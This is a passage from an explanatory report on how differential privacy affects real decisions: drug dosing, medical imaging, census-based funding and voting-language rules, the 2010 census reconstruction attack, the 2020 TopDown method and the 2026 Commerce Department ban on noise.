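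Accuracy varied widely around this average, depending on how the images were altered. When the images were brighter, the private model's accuracy fell to 27.6%, compared with 96.7% for the ordinary model. Fog and frost had similar effects, but JPEG compression and random speckles hardly changed the gap. Brightness, fog and frost all lighten the dark background, so an operator could probably remove much of the damage by standardising the images first. Reducing the privacy noise from σ = 1.3 to 0.7, which weakens privacy, helped less, raising average accuracy only to 77.4%.

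A common way to improve private models is to train on public data without noise and then fine-tune on the private data with DP-SGD. The network starts with useful features, so it needs fewer noisy steps. Xu and Chen cite earlier work in which this method raised the accuracy of private image models by 30%. But they also cite the objection that the public and private data in such tests are often very similar.

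Their theory describes what happens when the pretraining data and private data differ. Suppose pretraining has taught the network one feature for each of two classes, and the private data contain the same features rotated by an angle θ. As θ grows, the first class's feature overlaps less with its pretrained version (cos θ) and more with the other class's (sin θ). At 45° the two overlaps are equal, so the pretrained features no longer separate that class from the other. Beyond 45° they favor the wrong class, and pretraining can be worse than starting from scratch.

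Xu and Chen tested this by pretraining on upright images, then fine-tuning and testing on rotated ones:

| Rotation | MNIST | CIFAR-10, small network | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 99% | 70% | 91% |
| 22.5° | 97% | 59% | 66% |
| 45° | 94% | 51% | 43% |
| 67.5° | 94% | 49% | 37% |

ResNet-18, the larger network, gained the most from pretraining when the data matched but performed worse than the small network when they did not. A developer who chose between the networks using matching data would therefore have picked the worse one for heavily rotated images. Some of the decline would probably occur without DP, but the test did not include ordinary fine-tuning for comparison. The private data were also limited to part of the original test set, which left little data for learning new features.

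The divergence matters for decisions only if it changes the best choice. If a delivery firm pretrains its cost model on public traffic data from a city where rush hour falls at a different time, it may have to correct the model with data from its own journeys, and the privacy noise makes that harder.

In one respect DP makes a model more predictable. Kulynych and colleagues showed in *What You See is What You Get* (2022) that it narrows the gap between a model's behaviour on training data and on new data. Let φ be any quantity between 0 and 1 that depends on the model and one record, such as 1 if the decision for that record violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. Replacing a training record with a new one from the same distribution changes the probability of any model by a factor of at most e^ε, apart from δ. On average over datasets and training runs, it follows that

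φ on new cases ≤ e^ε · φ on training cases + δ

If 1% of decisions on the training cases are infeasible, then (ignoring δ) at most 1.1% of decisions on new cases will be infeasible at ε = 0.1, 2.7% at ε = 1 and 20% at ε = 3. The same holds for regret divided by its largest possible value.

The bound also covers failures under attack. Song and colleagues' most robust CIFAR-10 model failed on 3.9% of attacked training images and 53.4% of attacked new ones. DP training with ε below about 2.6 would rule out such a gap on average, but possibly just by making the model fail more often on the training images.

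The inequality assumes that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, but an operator can extend it to a known change in the mix of cases. If mountain roads make up 5% of past journeys but will make up 20% of future ones, the firm can calculate the training figure by counting each past mountain journey four times and every other journey 0.84 times. The bound then applies to the future mix, with δ multiplied by four. This reweighting does not work for a kind of road that never appears in the records.

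## Simulations of medical doses and public funding

Most of the experiments so far measure only accuracy, or regret on a benchmark problem. A few researchers have applied a real decision rule to private data and estimated the effects on people, such as how many more patients would die or which towns would lose translated ballots.

### Warfarin doses

Warfarin prevents blood clots. Too little leaves a patient at risk of a stroke and too much can cause severe bleeding, but the right dose can differ tenfold between patients. Doctors usually start everyone on the same dose and adjust it over the following weeks based on blood tests. Part of the variation is genetic, so researchers have built models that predict the dose from two genes, age, height and other medical details.

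Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, trained such models with DP on the records of 2,644 patients. They then simulated a clinical trial with patients drawn from another 853:

1. Give each patient a starting dose for two days. One group gets a fixed 10 mg, one gets a dose from an ordinary model, and one gets a dose from a private model.
2. Calculate how the patient's blood responds, using a physiological model that depends on the patient's genes and other characteristics.
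3. Adjust the dose at simulated clinic visits until day 90, following the rules of a real trial.
4. Add up the risks of stroke, bleeding and death, using published rates for each level of clotting.

With ε at 5 or below, the private models raised these risks to as much as 1.26 times their level under the fixed dose. Private regression reduced the risk of stroke and death only at ε = 20 or more, where one record may change the probability of an output by a factor of nearly 500 million.

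The fixed dose is a demanding comparison because it uses no patient records and so leaks nothing. A clinic has no reason to use a private model that does worse than the fixed dose. Comparing the private model only with the ordinary model would not have shown whether it does.

The trial also showed why prediction error alone is not a good measure of harm. Blood tests correct a bad starting dose within weeks, so a moderate error may do little damage. Overdoses and underdoses also cause different harms, which an average error does not distinguish. But the results depend on the accuracy of the physiological model, and real trials had not yet confirmed that genetic information improves dosing.

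Even without privacy noise, dosing models are imprecise. *Beyond Mean Absolute Error* (2026) reports an average error of about 10 to 11 mg a week for linear regression in proper tests on more than 1,000 patients. The lowest published error, 0.77 mg a week, comes from a test on only 64 patients.

### Two ways of adding the noise

Fredrikson and colleagues' private regression used the functional mechanism, which adds noise to the training objective. In linear regression, the objective is the total squared error. For weights w, patient features xᵢ and doses yᵢ, it expands to

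Σ(yᵢ − w·xᵢ)² = Σyᵢ² − 2w·(Σyᵢxᵢ) + wᵀ(Σxᵢxᵢᵀ)w

The objective depends on the patients' data only through the three sums. The mechanism adds Laplace noise to these sums and then finds the weights that minimise the noisy objective.

A little noise in the sums can cause a large error in the weights. With one feature, the best weight is B/A, where B = Σyᵢxᵢ and A = Σxᵢ². If B is 50 and A is 100, the weight is 0.5. If noise lowers A to 20, the weight becomes 2.5. If noise makes A negative, the objective has no minimum. With many features, the same can happen in any direction in which the patients differ little.

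Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, used the same data but added the noise at the end, a method called output perturbation. They first fit the model with a penalty of (λ/2)·‖w‖², which discourages large weights, and limit the length of w to R. The penalty gives the objective a guaranteed curvature, so replacing one patient's record can move the weights by at most

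(12R + 8) / (λn)

They then add noise in proportion to this distance divided by ε. A larger λ means less noise but pulls every prediction towards the same value. One version sets R = 1 and λ = √(d/(nε)), where d is the number of features, because tuning λ on the patients' data would use up privacy budget.

This version gave accurate models at ε = 0.1, while the functional mechanism needed an ε of at least 5. At ε = 0.2, an idealised version with the best possible λ and R had a mean squared error of 1.82, compared with 22.57 for the functional mechanism. Simulated risks of stroke, bleeding and death were also much lower than with the functional mechanism.

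However, the result at ε = 0.1 is hard to reconcile with the formula. With 14 features and 2,644 patients, λ is about 0.23, and the noise vector has an average length of about 4.6. The weight vector has a length of at most 1, so the noise should have ruined the predictions. The experiment may have added less noise than the proof requires, in which case the true ε would be higher. Another method, objective perturbation, was about as accurate in the same tests. It adds a random linear term to the objective before training.

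### Whether the loss is inherent

Fredrikson and colleagues concluded that "current DP mechanisms" fail at this task and asked for better ones, but they did not call the loss inherent. Showing that it is would require a proof that no mechanism can avoid it, like the one Kamath and Ullman gave for estimating means. Their bound suggests that privacy stops being the main source of error at about d/ε² records, where d is the number of quantities estimated. For 14 quantities at ε = 0.1, that is 1,400 records, fewer than the 2,644 available. Regression may need more, and the rule leaves out constants and logarithms, but it gives no reason to think the task is impossible. Researchers are still improving the mechanisms. *Approximating Functions with Approximate Privacy for Applications in Signal Estimation and Learning* (2023) presents a newer variant of the functional mechanism and tests it on data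 from the same warfarin project.

Better accuracy came with a different privacy problem, the model inversion attack designed by Fredrikson and colleagues. The attacker knows a patient's stable dose and some background details, such as age and height. The attacker enters each possible version of a gene into the model and picks the one that best explains the dose, after allowing for how common each version is. For one of the two genes, the attacker's pick was right up to 58% of the time, compared with 36% for a guess based only on how common the versions are.

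At ε = 0.2, the attack succeeded 45% of the time against Wu and colleagues' idealised model and 35% against the functional mechanism. The functional mechanism protected the gene only because its predictions were so poor that they revealed almost nothing. Training on more data also improved both the predictions and the attack. At ε = 0.5, using 90% of the data instead of 10% cut the squared error from 5.05 to 2.9 and raised the attack's success rate from 36% to 40%.

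Wu and colleagues argue that this will happen with any mechanism, because if the best possible model reveals the gene, a private model that comes close to it will too. Without DP, the attack was about 4% more accurate for patients in the training data than for others, but this difference disappeared at small ε. The rest of the leak comes from the general relationship between the gene and the dose, which DP does not hide, just as it does not hide the link between smoking and cancer. To protect patients from this leak, a hospital would have to restrict access to the model or to patients' doses.

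### Medical images

Medical AI now relies heavily on neural networks, which developers usually make private with DP-SGD. Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models*, trained a neural network on 153,502 chest X-rays to detect eight conditions, such as fluid around the lungs, and tested it on another 39,809. They measured AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition higher than a random patient without it, which would be 50% if the model guessed.

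| ε | All patients | Under 30 | 80 and over | Gap between the age groups (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 89.7% | 91.6% | 88.2% | 3.5 |
| 7.89 | 87.4% | 89.7% | 85.5% | 4.2 |
| 1.06 | 85.0% | 87.7% | 83.0% | 4.7 |
| 0.29 | 83.1% | 86.5% | 81.3% | 5.2 |

Even at ε = 0.29, the model lost only 6.6 points. But the guarantee covers one image, and the dataset has about four per patient. By simple accounting, a patient with four images is protected only at an ε of about 1.2. The model also started from weights trained without noise on 210,652 public chest X-rays. A hospital that works with a rarer type of scan may have no such collection.

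Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues conclude that private training largely did not amplify discrimination. The model did best on the youngest patients even though they were the smallest group, probably because their X-rays are easier to read. The gap between the youngest and oldest patients grew by about half as privacy became stronger, but this change is small compared with the reported standard deviations of around 4 points and may not be reliable.

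The difficulty of a diagnosis predicted the loss in AUROC better than its rarity did. At ε = 7.89, AUROC fell by 3.8 points for congestion, which was already hard to detect, and by only 1.6 points for fluid around the right lung. Across the eight conditions, the loss had almost no correlation with the number of cases (r = 0.06). Xu and Chen's theory predicts larger losses for both faint features and rare cases. These results fit only the first prediction, but eight conditions are too few to be conclusive.

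A second test used 1,625 abdominal CT scans, about half of them from patients with pancreatic cancer. AUROC was 99.7% without privacy, 99.3% at ε = 8, 95.6% at ε = 1.06 and 86.8% at ε = 0.29. With only 975 training scans, strong privacy reduced performance more than it did on the X-rays, and it affected some patients far more than others. At ε = 0.29, accuracy for the second-oldest quarter of patients was 9.5 points below that for other patients, compared with 0.3 points without privacy, though that quarter had only about 80 test scans. The privacy guarantee was also weaker than is usually advised, because δ was 0.001, or about one divided by the number of training scans.

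### Accuracy across medicine

Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies published up to March 2025. They found that models usually remain clinically acceptable at ε ≈ 10, particularly for images, but often lose substantial accuracy at ε ≈ 1. The table gives the accuracy that five of the studies reported:

| Data | No privacy | Weaker privacy | Stronger privacy |
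|---|---|---|---|
| Brain MRI | 90.1% | 90% (ε = 10) | 81.6% (ε = 1) |
| Chest X-ray | 93% | 91% (ε = 10) | 85% (ε = 1) |
| Speech disorders | 99% | 95% (ε = 7.5) | 88% (ε = 0.9) |
| Time series | 88% | 78% (ε = 10) | 75% (ε = 2) |
| Skin photographs | 69% | 61% (ε = 10) | 43% (ε = 3) |

The same ε can therefore lead to almost no loss in one task and a ten-point loss in another. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the larger losses to smaller datasets and more varied inputs. Poor tuning may also contribute. In one study of tissue images, accuracy was 81% at ε = 2.9 but only 78% at ε = 10, even though ε = 10 gives a weaker guarantee and needs less noise.

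One study trained chest X-ray models with differential privacy (DP) and tested them on patients from other institutions. AUROC ranged from 68% to 90% without privacy and from 67% to 89% at ε ≈ 1, so privacy lowered performance almost not at all under this distribution shift. In Tursynbek and colleagues' test on corrupted digits, the shift made the performance loss from privacy much larger. The effect of DP under shift seems to depend on the kind of shift and the training method.

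Only five of the 74 studies compared the effects on different groups of patients, and three of those came from Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues, who also contributed to the review. AUROC and accuracy also don't measure how many patients would receive the wrong treatment. To find out, researchers would have to simulate the treatment decisions, as Fredrikson and colleagues did.

### Decisions that depend on the random seed

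Average accuracy can also hide how much the decision about one person depends on chance. Private training uses random noise, so two runs on the same records give different models. The two models may give the same patient opposite diagnoses, even though they are equally private and about equally accurate.

Kulynych, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrary Decisions are a Hidden Cost of Differentially Private Training*, measured how often this happens. If a share p of the possible models gives a person a positive decision, they define disagreement as

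μ = 4p(1 − p)

This is 0 if all models agree and 1 if they split evenly.

For a linear classifier with normal noise added to its weights, they derive p exactly:

p = Φ(m/σ)

Here m is the ordinary model's score for the person, the sum of the person's features, each multiplied by its weight in the model. A positive score gives a positive decision, and zero is the decision boundary. σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each weight, and Φ is the normal distribution function. This form of the formula assumes that the person's feature vector has length 1. If m is twice σ, about 98% of noisy models give the same decision as the ordinary one. If m equals σ, 84% do, and if m is half of σ, 69% do.

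Kulynych and colleagues used objective perturbation to train 5,000 models on each of several datasets, changing only the random seed. One record described a 56-year-old patient with a malignant tumour. At ε = 2.5, disagreement on this record was about 55%, which means that roughly 84% of the models correctly classified the tumour as malignant. At ε = 0.5, 58% classified it as malignant and 42% as benign.

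On synthetic data, disagreement could be as high as 0.8 for some records even when accuracy fell by only one percentage point. A disagreement of 0.8 means that 28% of the models contradicted the majority. In data on contraceptive choice, disagreement was higher for people under 30 than for those between 30 and 40.

An operator who judges a system by regret may not mind that the models disagree, because they disagree mostly about cases near the decision boundary. If two routes are almost equally good, either is fine. A tumour may also fall near the boundary, however, even though one answer is much worse than the other. Asking the same system again wouldn't give the patient a useful second opinion, because the developer draws the noise once and the finished model gives the same answer every time.

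Disagreement between models has no easy remedy. Training many models and then taking a majority vote or picking the most accurate one uses more privacy budget. A more accurate mechanism may not help, since models with the same accuracy can show different amounts of disagreement. Kulynych and colleagues recommend measuring disagreement before using a model. They prove that 5,000 training runs are enough to estimate it to within 0.08 for one person, with 95% confidence, and that the number of runs needed grows only logarithmically with the number of people. The results of such an audit are not private, though, so the developer cannot simply publish them.

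### Small places near a threshold

Public agencies often feed published statistics into a fixed rule. In *Fair Decision Making Using Privacy-Protected Data*, Pujol, McKenna and colleagues (2020) simulated three such rules using statistics with privacy noise added. The US Census Bureau was then designing its noise system for the 2020 census, but the study tested standard mechanisms, not the Bureau's own.

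Under the US Voting Rights Act, some counties and towns must provide election materials in a minority language. To qualify, a place must have more than 5% of its voting-age citizens, or more than 10,000 of them, who speak the language and have limited English. This group's illiteracy rate must also exceed a national figure, which was 1.31% in this test.

Suppose three places each have a share of 5.2%, just above the threshold. The agency adds Laplace noise at ε = 0.1 to the number of people with limited English. For simplicity, assume the other figures are exact and each place meets the literacy condition.

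| Voting-age citizens | With limited English | Number needed | Chance of losing assistance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52 | 50 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 520 | 500 | 7% |
| 100,000 | 5,200 | 5,000 | About one in a billion |

The noise has the same scale everywhere and averages zero. But the smallest place is only two people above the threshold, while the largest is 200 above it. A small error in the count can therefore put the smallest place below the threshold, and it then loses all assistance.

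Pujol and colleagues found this pattern in real data on Spanish speakers, where 175 of 5,180 places qualified for assistance. At ε = 0.1, Maricopa County in Arizona, with more than four million residents, kept its assistance in every run, while Knox County in Texas, with fewer than 4,000, kept it in only 63% of runs. At ε = 1, 92% of the qualifying places kept their assistance at least 95% of the time, but the lowest rate for any of them was about 55%.

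They also tested DAWA, a mechanism that groups similar places together to reduce noise. As with regret, a smaller error in the statistics did not guarantee a better decision. At ε = 0.01, DAWA's counts had 30% less error than those from the Laplace mechanism, but the decisions based on them were worse. Some qualifying places lost their assistance in every run because DAWA had grouped them with places that did not qualify.

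An agency can protect such places by changing the decision rule instead of the noise. In Pujol and colleagues' method, the agency calculates the probability that a place truly qualifies, given its noisy counts, and grants assistance if that probability exceeds a chosen threshold. At ε = 1, the ordinary rule wrongly included 334 places on average. Lowering the threshold until every qualifying place kept its assistance at least 80% of the time raised that number to 870. The extra places would have to pay to print materials that the law does not require, but no one would lose their vote as a result.

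### How rounding moves money to small districts

The second rule divides federal money for disadvantaged children among school districts. A district's share depends on its number of eligible children, weighted by what its state spends per pupil. Although this rule has no threshold, random noise does not cancel out over the years, because the agency has to round negative noisy counts up to zero.

Suppose a district has 8 eligible children. At ε = 0.1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 14, so the noisy count is negative 22% of the time. Rounding a negative count to zero always brings it closer to the truth. But the agency corrects only the errors that are too low and leaves the high ones alone, so the average rises. For a true count c, the average after rounding is

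c + e^(−εc) / (2ε)

| True number of children | Average count at ε = 0.1 | Average count at ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.2 | 54 |
| 100 | 100 | 118 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

If the budget is fixed, the extra money for small districts comes from the large ones. Suppose a state has one city district with 5,000 eligible children and 100 rural districts with 8 each. The city should receive 86% of the money. At ε = 0.01, the rural districts appear to have about 5,400 children in total instead of 800, and the city's share falls to about 48%.

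Rounding is post-processing, so it leaves the privacy guarantee intact. Zhu, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck (2022), in *Post-processing of Differentially Private Data*, derived bounds on the unfairness that such post-processing causes and designed a method that reduces it when the data are used to divide funds.

Pujol and colleagues simulated the funding rule for 888 districts in Michigan, using the number of children eligible for free school lunches. At ε = 0.1, the average overpayments and underpayments added up to $1,606 per million dollars. At ε = 0.001, they added up to $563,960, and the largest districts lost about half their money. The smallest districts gained many times their proper share. Pujol and colleagues report a gain of about 500-fold, which is more than the formula above gives for a district of 8 children, the smallest in their data. The effect was weaker in Florida, which has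 fewer and larger districts.

These figures understate the problem for a district that needs money every year. They measure each district's average payment over many draws of the noise, so a year with no money and a year with twice the proper amount cancel out. In the example with 8 children and ε = 0.1, the district is overpaid on average but gets nothing in about one year out of five.

An agency has to divide its privacy budget among everything it publishes, so the ε for a single count can be far below the total. A value as small as 0.001 may therefore be realistic.

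With DAWA, a larger district could receive less funding on average than a smaller one. At ε = 0.001, this affected 381 of the 888 districts. Pujol and colleagues show that this cannot happen with the Laplace mechanism.

They also designed a payment rule that protects every district from loss with 95% probability. It adds a safety margin to each district's count, which increases the required budget by about 8% at ε = 0.1 and to more than five times the original amount at ε = 0.001.

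### Seats in parliament

The third rule divides the 543 seats in the lower house of India's parliament among 35 states and territories. Each one's exact share of seats, called its quota, is usually not a whole number, so the rule in the simulation rounds it to the nearest whole number, with a minimum of one.

Adding noise to the population figures made the average allocation fairer when ε was between about 0.0000014 and 0.00038. A state with a quota of 2.4 seats always gets two under the ordinary rule. With noise, it sometimes gets three, so its average moves closer to 2.4. But a parliament uses only one allocation, and noise widened the gap between the most and least favoured states in any single allocation.

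State populations are so large that noise at ordinary values of ε would hardly ever change a seat. The same rule is more sensitive to noise when it divides seats on a school board. Noise at ε = 0.0001 has the same relative effect on a state of a million people as noise at ε = 0.1 has on a school of a thousand.

### Survey error compared with privacy noise

Pujol and colleagues treated the published statistics as correct and counted every change as an error caused by privacy. Published statistics already contain errors, because agencies estimate many of them from samples. If an estimate of the number of poor children has a sampling error of 40 and the agency adds privacy noise with a standard deviation of 14, the combined error is √(40² + 14²), or about 42.4, which is only 6% larger than the sampling error alone.

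Steed, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy*, made this comparison for the same school funding programme. In their simulation, ordinary data error cost districts roughly $1 billion a year in funds they were entitled to, and privacy noise at ε = 0.1 added about $50 million. The ordinary data error also fell especially hard on marginalised groups.

The comparison suggests that an agency worried about fair funding should look first at the survey and the formula. The added loss from privacy noise still harms districts, even if most of their missing money is due to an older problem. In a full count, where sampling error is small, privacy noise may be the larger source of error.

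Steed and colleagues found that changes to the funding rules can reduce the unequal effects of both kinds of error. One option is to base payments on averages over several years. If the errors in different years are independent, a five-year average reduces random error from either sampling or privacy noise by a factor of about 2.2. But a district where poverty rises suddenly then has to wait longer for the extra money.

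## The US census: noise adopted in 2020 and banned in 2026

When Pujol and colleagues simulated their three rules, the Census Bureau had not yet decided how to protect the 2020 census. It then chose differential privacy and applied it to figures that states need to draw voting districts and that are used in dividing at least $675 billion of federal money a year. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which includes the Bureau, banned the method.

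### How published tables gave away individual records

The Bureau protected the 2010 census mainly by swapping the records of some households between places. It published tables for areas as small as a census block, some of which have one resident. It was stricter with individual records, releasing only a 10% sample and locating each person only within an area of at least 100,000 people. The Bureau assumed that a table of counts reveals less than a list of people.

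Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, tested that assumption by reconstructing individual records from the tables, which is possible because the tables overlap. Suppose a block has four residents. One table gives their sex and age group: a man and a woman aged 40 to 44, a woman aged 70 to 74, and a girl aged 5 to 9. The same table for White residents lists only the three adults, and a third table counts three White residents and one Asian resident. The girl must therefore be Asian. Anyone with a commercial file of names, addresses and ages can then attach her name to the record.

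For a real block, a computer treats each published count as an equation and searches for a list of people that satisfies every equation. The Bureau had published more than 150 billion statistics about 309 million people, nearly 500 per person. Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the 180 sets of tables to reconstruct each person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity. In 70% of blocks, home to 97 million people, an attacker who sorted ages into 38 groups could confirm from the published tables alone that every reconstructed record was right.

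They had reconstructed the swapped file, so they next checked whether swapping still protected anyone. They looked at people who were unique in their block by sex and age and whose race or ethnicity differed from that of most of their neighbours. In the perfectly reconstructed blocks, an attacker could infer the true census answers of 3.4 million such people with 95% accuracy.

### What the critics dispute

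The Bureau had earlier estimated that an attacker could re-identify 179 million people, or 58% of the population. Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of lists of records fit the published tables, and that each list attaches different identities to the records. A match is weak evidence of re-identification unless the list is proven to be the only one that fits.

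The 2023 paper answers Muralidhar's objection for the 70% of blocks where the attacker can check the reconstruction, but these are mostly small blocks and hold only 31% of the population. In the other blocks, several lists may fit the published tables, so the objection still largely holds.

Other critics, including Ruggles and Van Riper, argued that the attack does no better than guessing. In a block where nearly everyone is White, guessing "White" is usually right, so a high success rate there isn't evidence that the tables reveal anything. The 95% accuracy for people who differ from their neighbours therefore matters most, because guessing the majority is always wrong for them.

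These 3.4 million people are about 1% of the population, far fewer than the original figure of 179 million, but they have the most reason to want protection. Most of the researchers worked or had worked for the Bureau and were testing the case for its own decision. Outsiders can still repeat the reconstruction because it uses public tables, but only the Bureau can check the inferred answers against the confidential responses.

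### The 2020 method

Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022), in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm*, describe the replacement. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Fix the figures that will carry no noise. The most important are the state population totals, which determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives.
2. Count people nationally by combinations of characteristics such as race, ethnicity and voting age, and add noise from a whole-number version of the normal distribution.
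3. Find non-negative whole numbers that are close to the noisy counts and agree with the fixed totals.
4. Repeat for states, counties, tracts, groups of blocks and single blocks. At each level, require the counts to add up to those of the level above.
5. Convert the final counts into an artificial list with one record per person, and produce every table from that list.

The Bureau could have added noise only to the blocks and summed them to get everything else. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (2022) explains why it did not: the errors pile up as blocks are combined. Suppose that spending the whole privacy budget on blocks gives each block count an error with a standard deviation of 2. Splitting the budget equally over six levels raises this to 2√6, or 4.9, but every level then has its own measurement. With 50 people per block, and before the adjustment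 in step 3, the errors are:

| Area | People | Noise on blocks only | Noise at every level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 50 | 2 (4%) | 4.9 (10%) |
| Tract of 80 blocks | 4,000 | 18 (0.4%) | 4.9 (0.1%) |
| County of 1,000 blocks | 50,000 | 63 (0.1%) | 4.9 (0.01%) |

The top-down method makes counts less accurate for the smallest areas and much more accurate for larger ones. The Bureau could split the privacy budget unequally between geographic levels. *Census TopDown* (2022), a study of the method's effects on redistricting, analysed a simplified version and found that errors at high levels shrink greatly as they pass to lower levels, so giving most of the budget to the lowest levels may be best for small areas.

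### How much privacy and how much error

The Bureau kept its accounts in a different unit, ρ, which suits normal noise better than ε does. For the redistricting data it set ρ = 2.63. The standard conversion is

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ))

which gives about 18 at δ = 10⁻¹⁰. (The Bureau announced a total of 19.61 in 2021, the sum of separate figures for people and housing units.) An ε of 18 lets one record change the probability of an output by a factor of about 80 million, which sounds like no protection at all.

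The guarantee is weak, but not as weak as that reading suggests. Abowd and colleagues warn that a single pair of ε and δ gives a very incomplete picture, because ρ corresponds to a whole curve of such pairs. With normally distributed noise, changing one record shifts the output by at most √(2ρ), or 2.3, standard deviations. An attacker who knows everyone else's record and accepts a 5% false-alarm rate can then detect the change at most 74% of the time. Pure DP allows the same detection rate at ε ≈ 2.7. The guarantee covers only the redistricting data, and the Bureau used additional privacy budget for later tables.

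The Bureau also chose the budget in an unusual order, with officials generally setting a minimum accuracy and then asking for the smallest privacy loss that would achieve it. They wanted the share of the largest racial or ethnic group in any area with at least 500 people to be within five percentage points of the confidential figure at least 95% of the time. No such target applied to single blocks, and the Bureau advised users to combine them.

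### The redistricting dispute

Congressional districts within a state must have almost equal populations. In *The use of differential privacy for census data and its impact on redistricting*, Kenny, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) tested whether mapmakers could still draw such districts. They simulated many possible maps using demonstration data, which the Bureau had produced by running its new system on the 2010 census.

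They found that the system tended to undercount precincts with a mix of races or parties. The likely cause is the same adjustment to non-negative counts that moved money to small districts in the funding simulations. In a precinct where everyone belongs to one group, all other groups have a true count of zero, so the adjustment tends to add people. Because the total for the larger area is held steady, mixed precincts lose people.

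Kenny and colleagues concluded that maps drawn from such data would probably violate the "one person, one vote" rule as courts interpret it. They added that the noise did not prevent accurate predictions of a person's race from their name and address.

*Census TopDown* reported more reassuring results. Detailed census records are confidential for 72 years, so the researchers ran the algorithm on reconstructed data for Texas. They found that mapmakers could still draw districts with tolerable population balance, and that analysts could still detect racially polarised voting, which is central to Voting Rights Act cases.

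The disagreement arises partly because Kenny and colleagues used demonstration files with an ε of at most 12.2, while the final release had less noise. Scale also matters, because an error of 100 people is about 0.01% of a congressional district, which has about 760,000. That error is serious if the law requires districts to be equal to the last person, but trivial if the aim is equal representation, because the census count itself is much less exact than that.

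Whether predicting someone's race from census data violates their privacy depends on how privacy is defined. DP does not hide general patterns, such as the link between smoking and cancer. If most people with a certain surname in a certain neighbourhood are Hispanic, accurate census data will show it, whether or not any particular person responds. People who object to such inferences will find DP inadequate, but swapping doesn't prevent these inferences either.

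### The lawsuits

Alabama asked a federal court in 2021 to stop the Bureau from using DP, and the judges refused. A later case has reached the Supreme Court, but in their *Jurisdictional Statement*, the University of South Florida College Republicans and others object to imputation, not DP. The Bureau uses imputation to fill in people it could not reach, and added at least 10.9 million people this way in 2020, 3.4% of the population. The plaintiffs argue that a proper count would have given Florida another seat in the House.

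A divided three-judge court dismissed the case on 7 July 2026. The majority held that the plaintiffs had no standing and had sued too late. In October the Department of Justice filed its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, asking the Supreme Court to uphold the dismissal. By early December there was no news of a ruling.

Privacy noise could not have deprived Florida of the seat, because the Bureau added none to the state totals. The Bureau's follow-up survey estimated that the census had missed a net 3.48% of Florida's residents, about 760,000 people. Undercounting is an older problem and a larger one than the noise, at least for big areas, as with the sampling error in the school funding programme, but for a block of 50 people the noise may well be larger.

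### The order of June 2026

On 4 June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026), also known as DAO 216-26, took effect. It applies to everything that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) publish, and ranks the methods:

- Coarsening, such as rounding, grouping or giving ranges, is the preferred method for all products.
- Suppression is a last resort, for cases where the law forbids coarsening or where coarsening would largely defeat the accuracy or usefulness of the product.
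- Noise is forbidden for every product.

The department gives accuracy as its reason. Its primary objective is "accurate and objective information", to be balanced with confidentiality and relevance, and it declares noise inconsistent with its policies. It notes that different laws govern different products and tells the agencies to assess each product separately. But it does not estimate the error that noise had caused or compare it with the error from coarsening.

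The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* says the new policy is meant to address concerns that noise had made the statistics less accurate and less trustworthy. The Bureau calls the order a "positive shift" but concedes that coarsening and suppression can reduce the amount and detail of data, especially for small areas and groups.

The Bureau counts swapping and synthetic data as noise, so the order also rules out the method it used from 1990 to 2010. For 2030, the Bureau must choose between publishing much less detail and accepting more risk to confidentiality. Abowd and colleagues (2023) compared the 2020 system with suppression and with stronger swapping. They concluded that the alternatives would either fail to protect confidentiality or damage the redistricting data too much.

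The ban does not affect products already published, including the 2020 census. Outside researchers who work with confidential records in secure facilities may still use noise if they state that the views are their own.

### Objections and effects so far

A week after the order, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines argued in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that banning noise does not remove the trade-off between privacy and usable data. The Association of Public Data Users (APDU) made the same point in *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026) and predicted less privacy, less usable data, or both. It expects rural areas to lose most. In Kansas, for example, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 inhabitants, and even county-level figures for them may be hard to publish. A school district that plans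 by single year of age might get data only for five- or ten-year age groups. APDU adds that some critics of the 2020 method also oppose the order.

The first visible effect was on the American Community Survey (ACS), the yearly survey that supplies most local figures on income, housing and education. On 4 August the Bureau postponed its one-year estimates for 2025 without giving a new date. A month later the Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organisations, wrote to the Secretary of Commerce and called the delay a direct result of the order. The American Statistical Association was among those who signed the letter.

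The Bureau released the estimates on 29 October, the date of its press kit, the *2025 American Community Survey 1-year Estimates* (2026). They usually appear in September, so they were only weeks late. They cover only places with at least 65,000 people, or 20,000 for a shorter set of tables, and confidentiality is easiest to protect in places that large.

The five-year estimates, which cover small places, will be a better test. On 4 December the Census Bureau (2026) announced that it aimed to release them in January 2027. It gave no reason for the date, which may or may not be another effect of the order.

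Among the Bureau's other products, most economic indicators already use suppression and will not change. The Quarterly Financial Report will go back to suppression. The Bureau is looking for a new method for County Business Patterns, which gives local figures on firms and jobs. Statistics built from state unemployment-insurance records can keep their noise for now, because agreements with the states require it. The ACS is to comply fully by 2029.

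According to the Data Foundation's *Understanding the Department of Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance Order 216-26*, Bureau leaders told statisticians at a conference in Boston that they were not discontinuing any product. The Bureau could keep every product and still publish much less detail in each. Wang (2026), in *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, reports that there may also be less new data for redistricting.

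### Noise, coarsening and suppression compared

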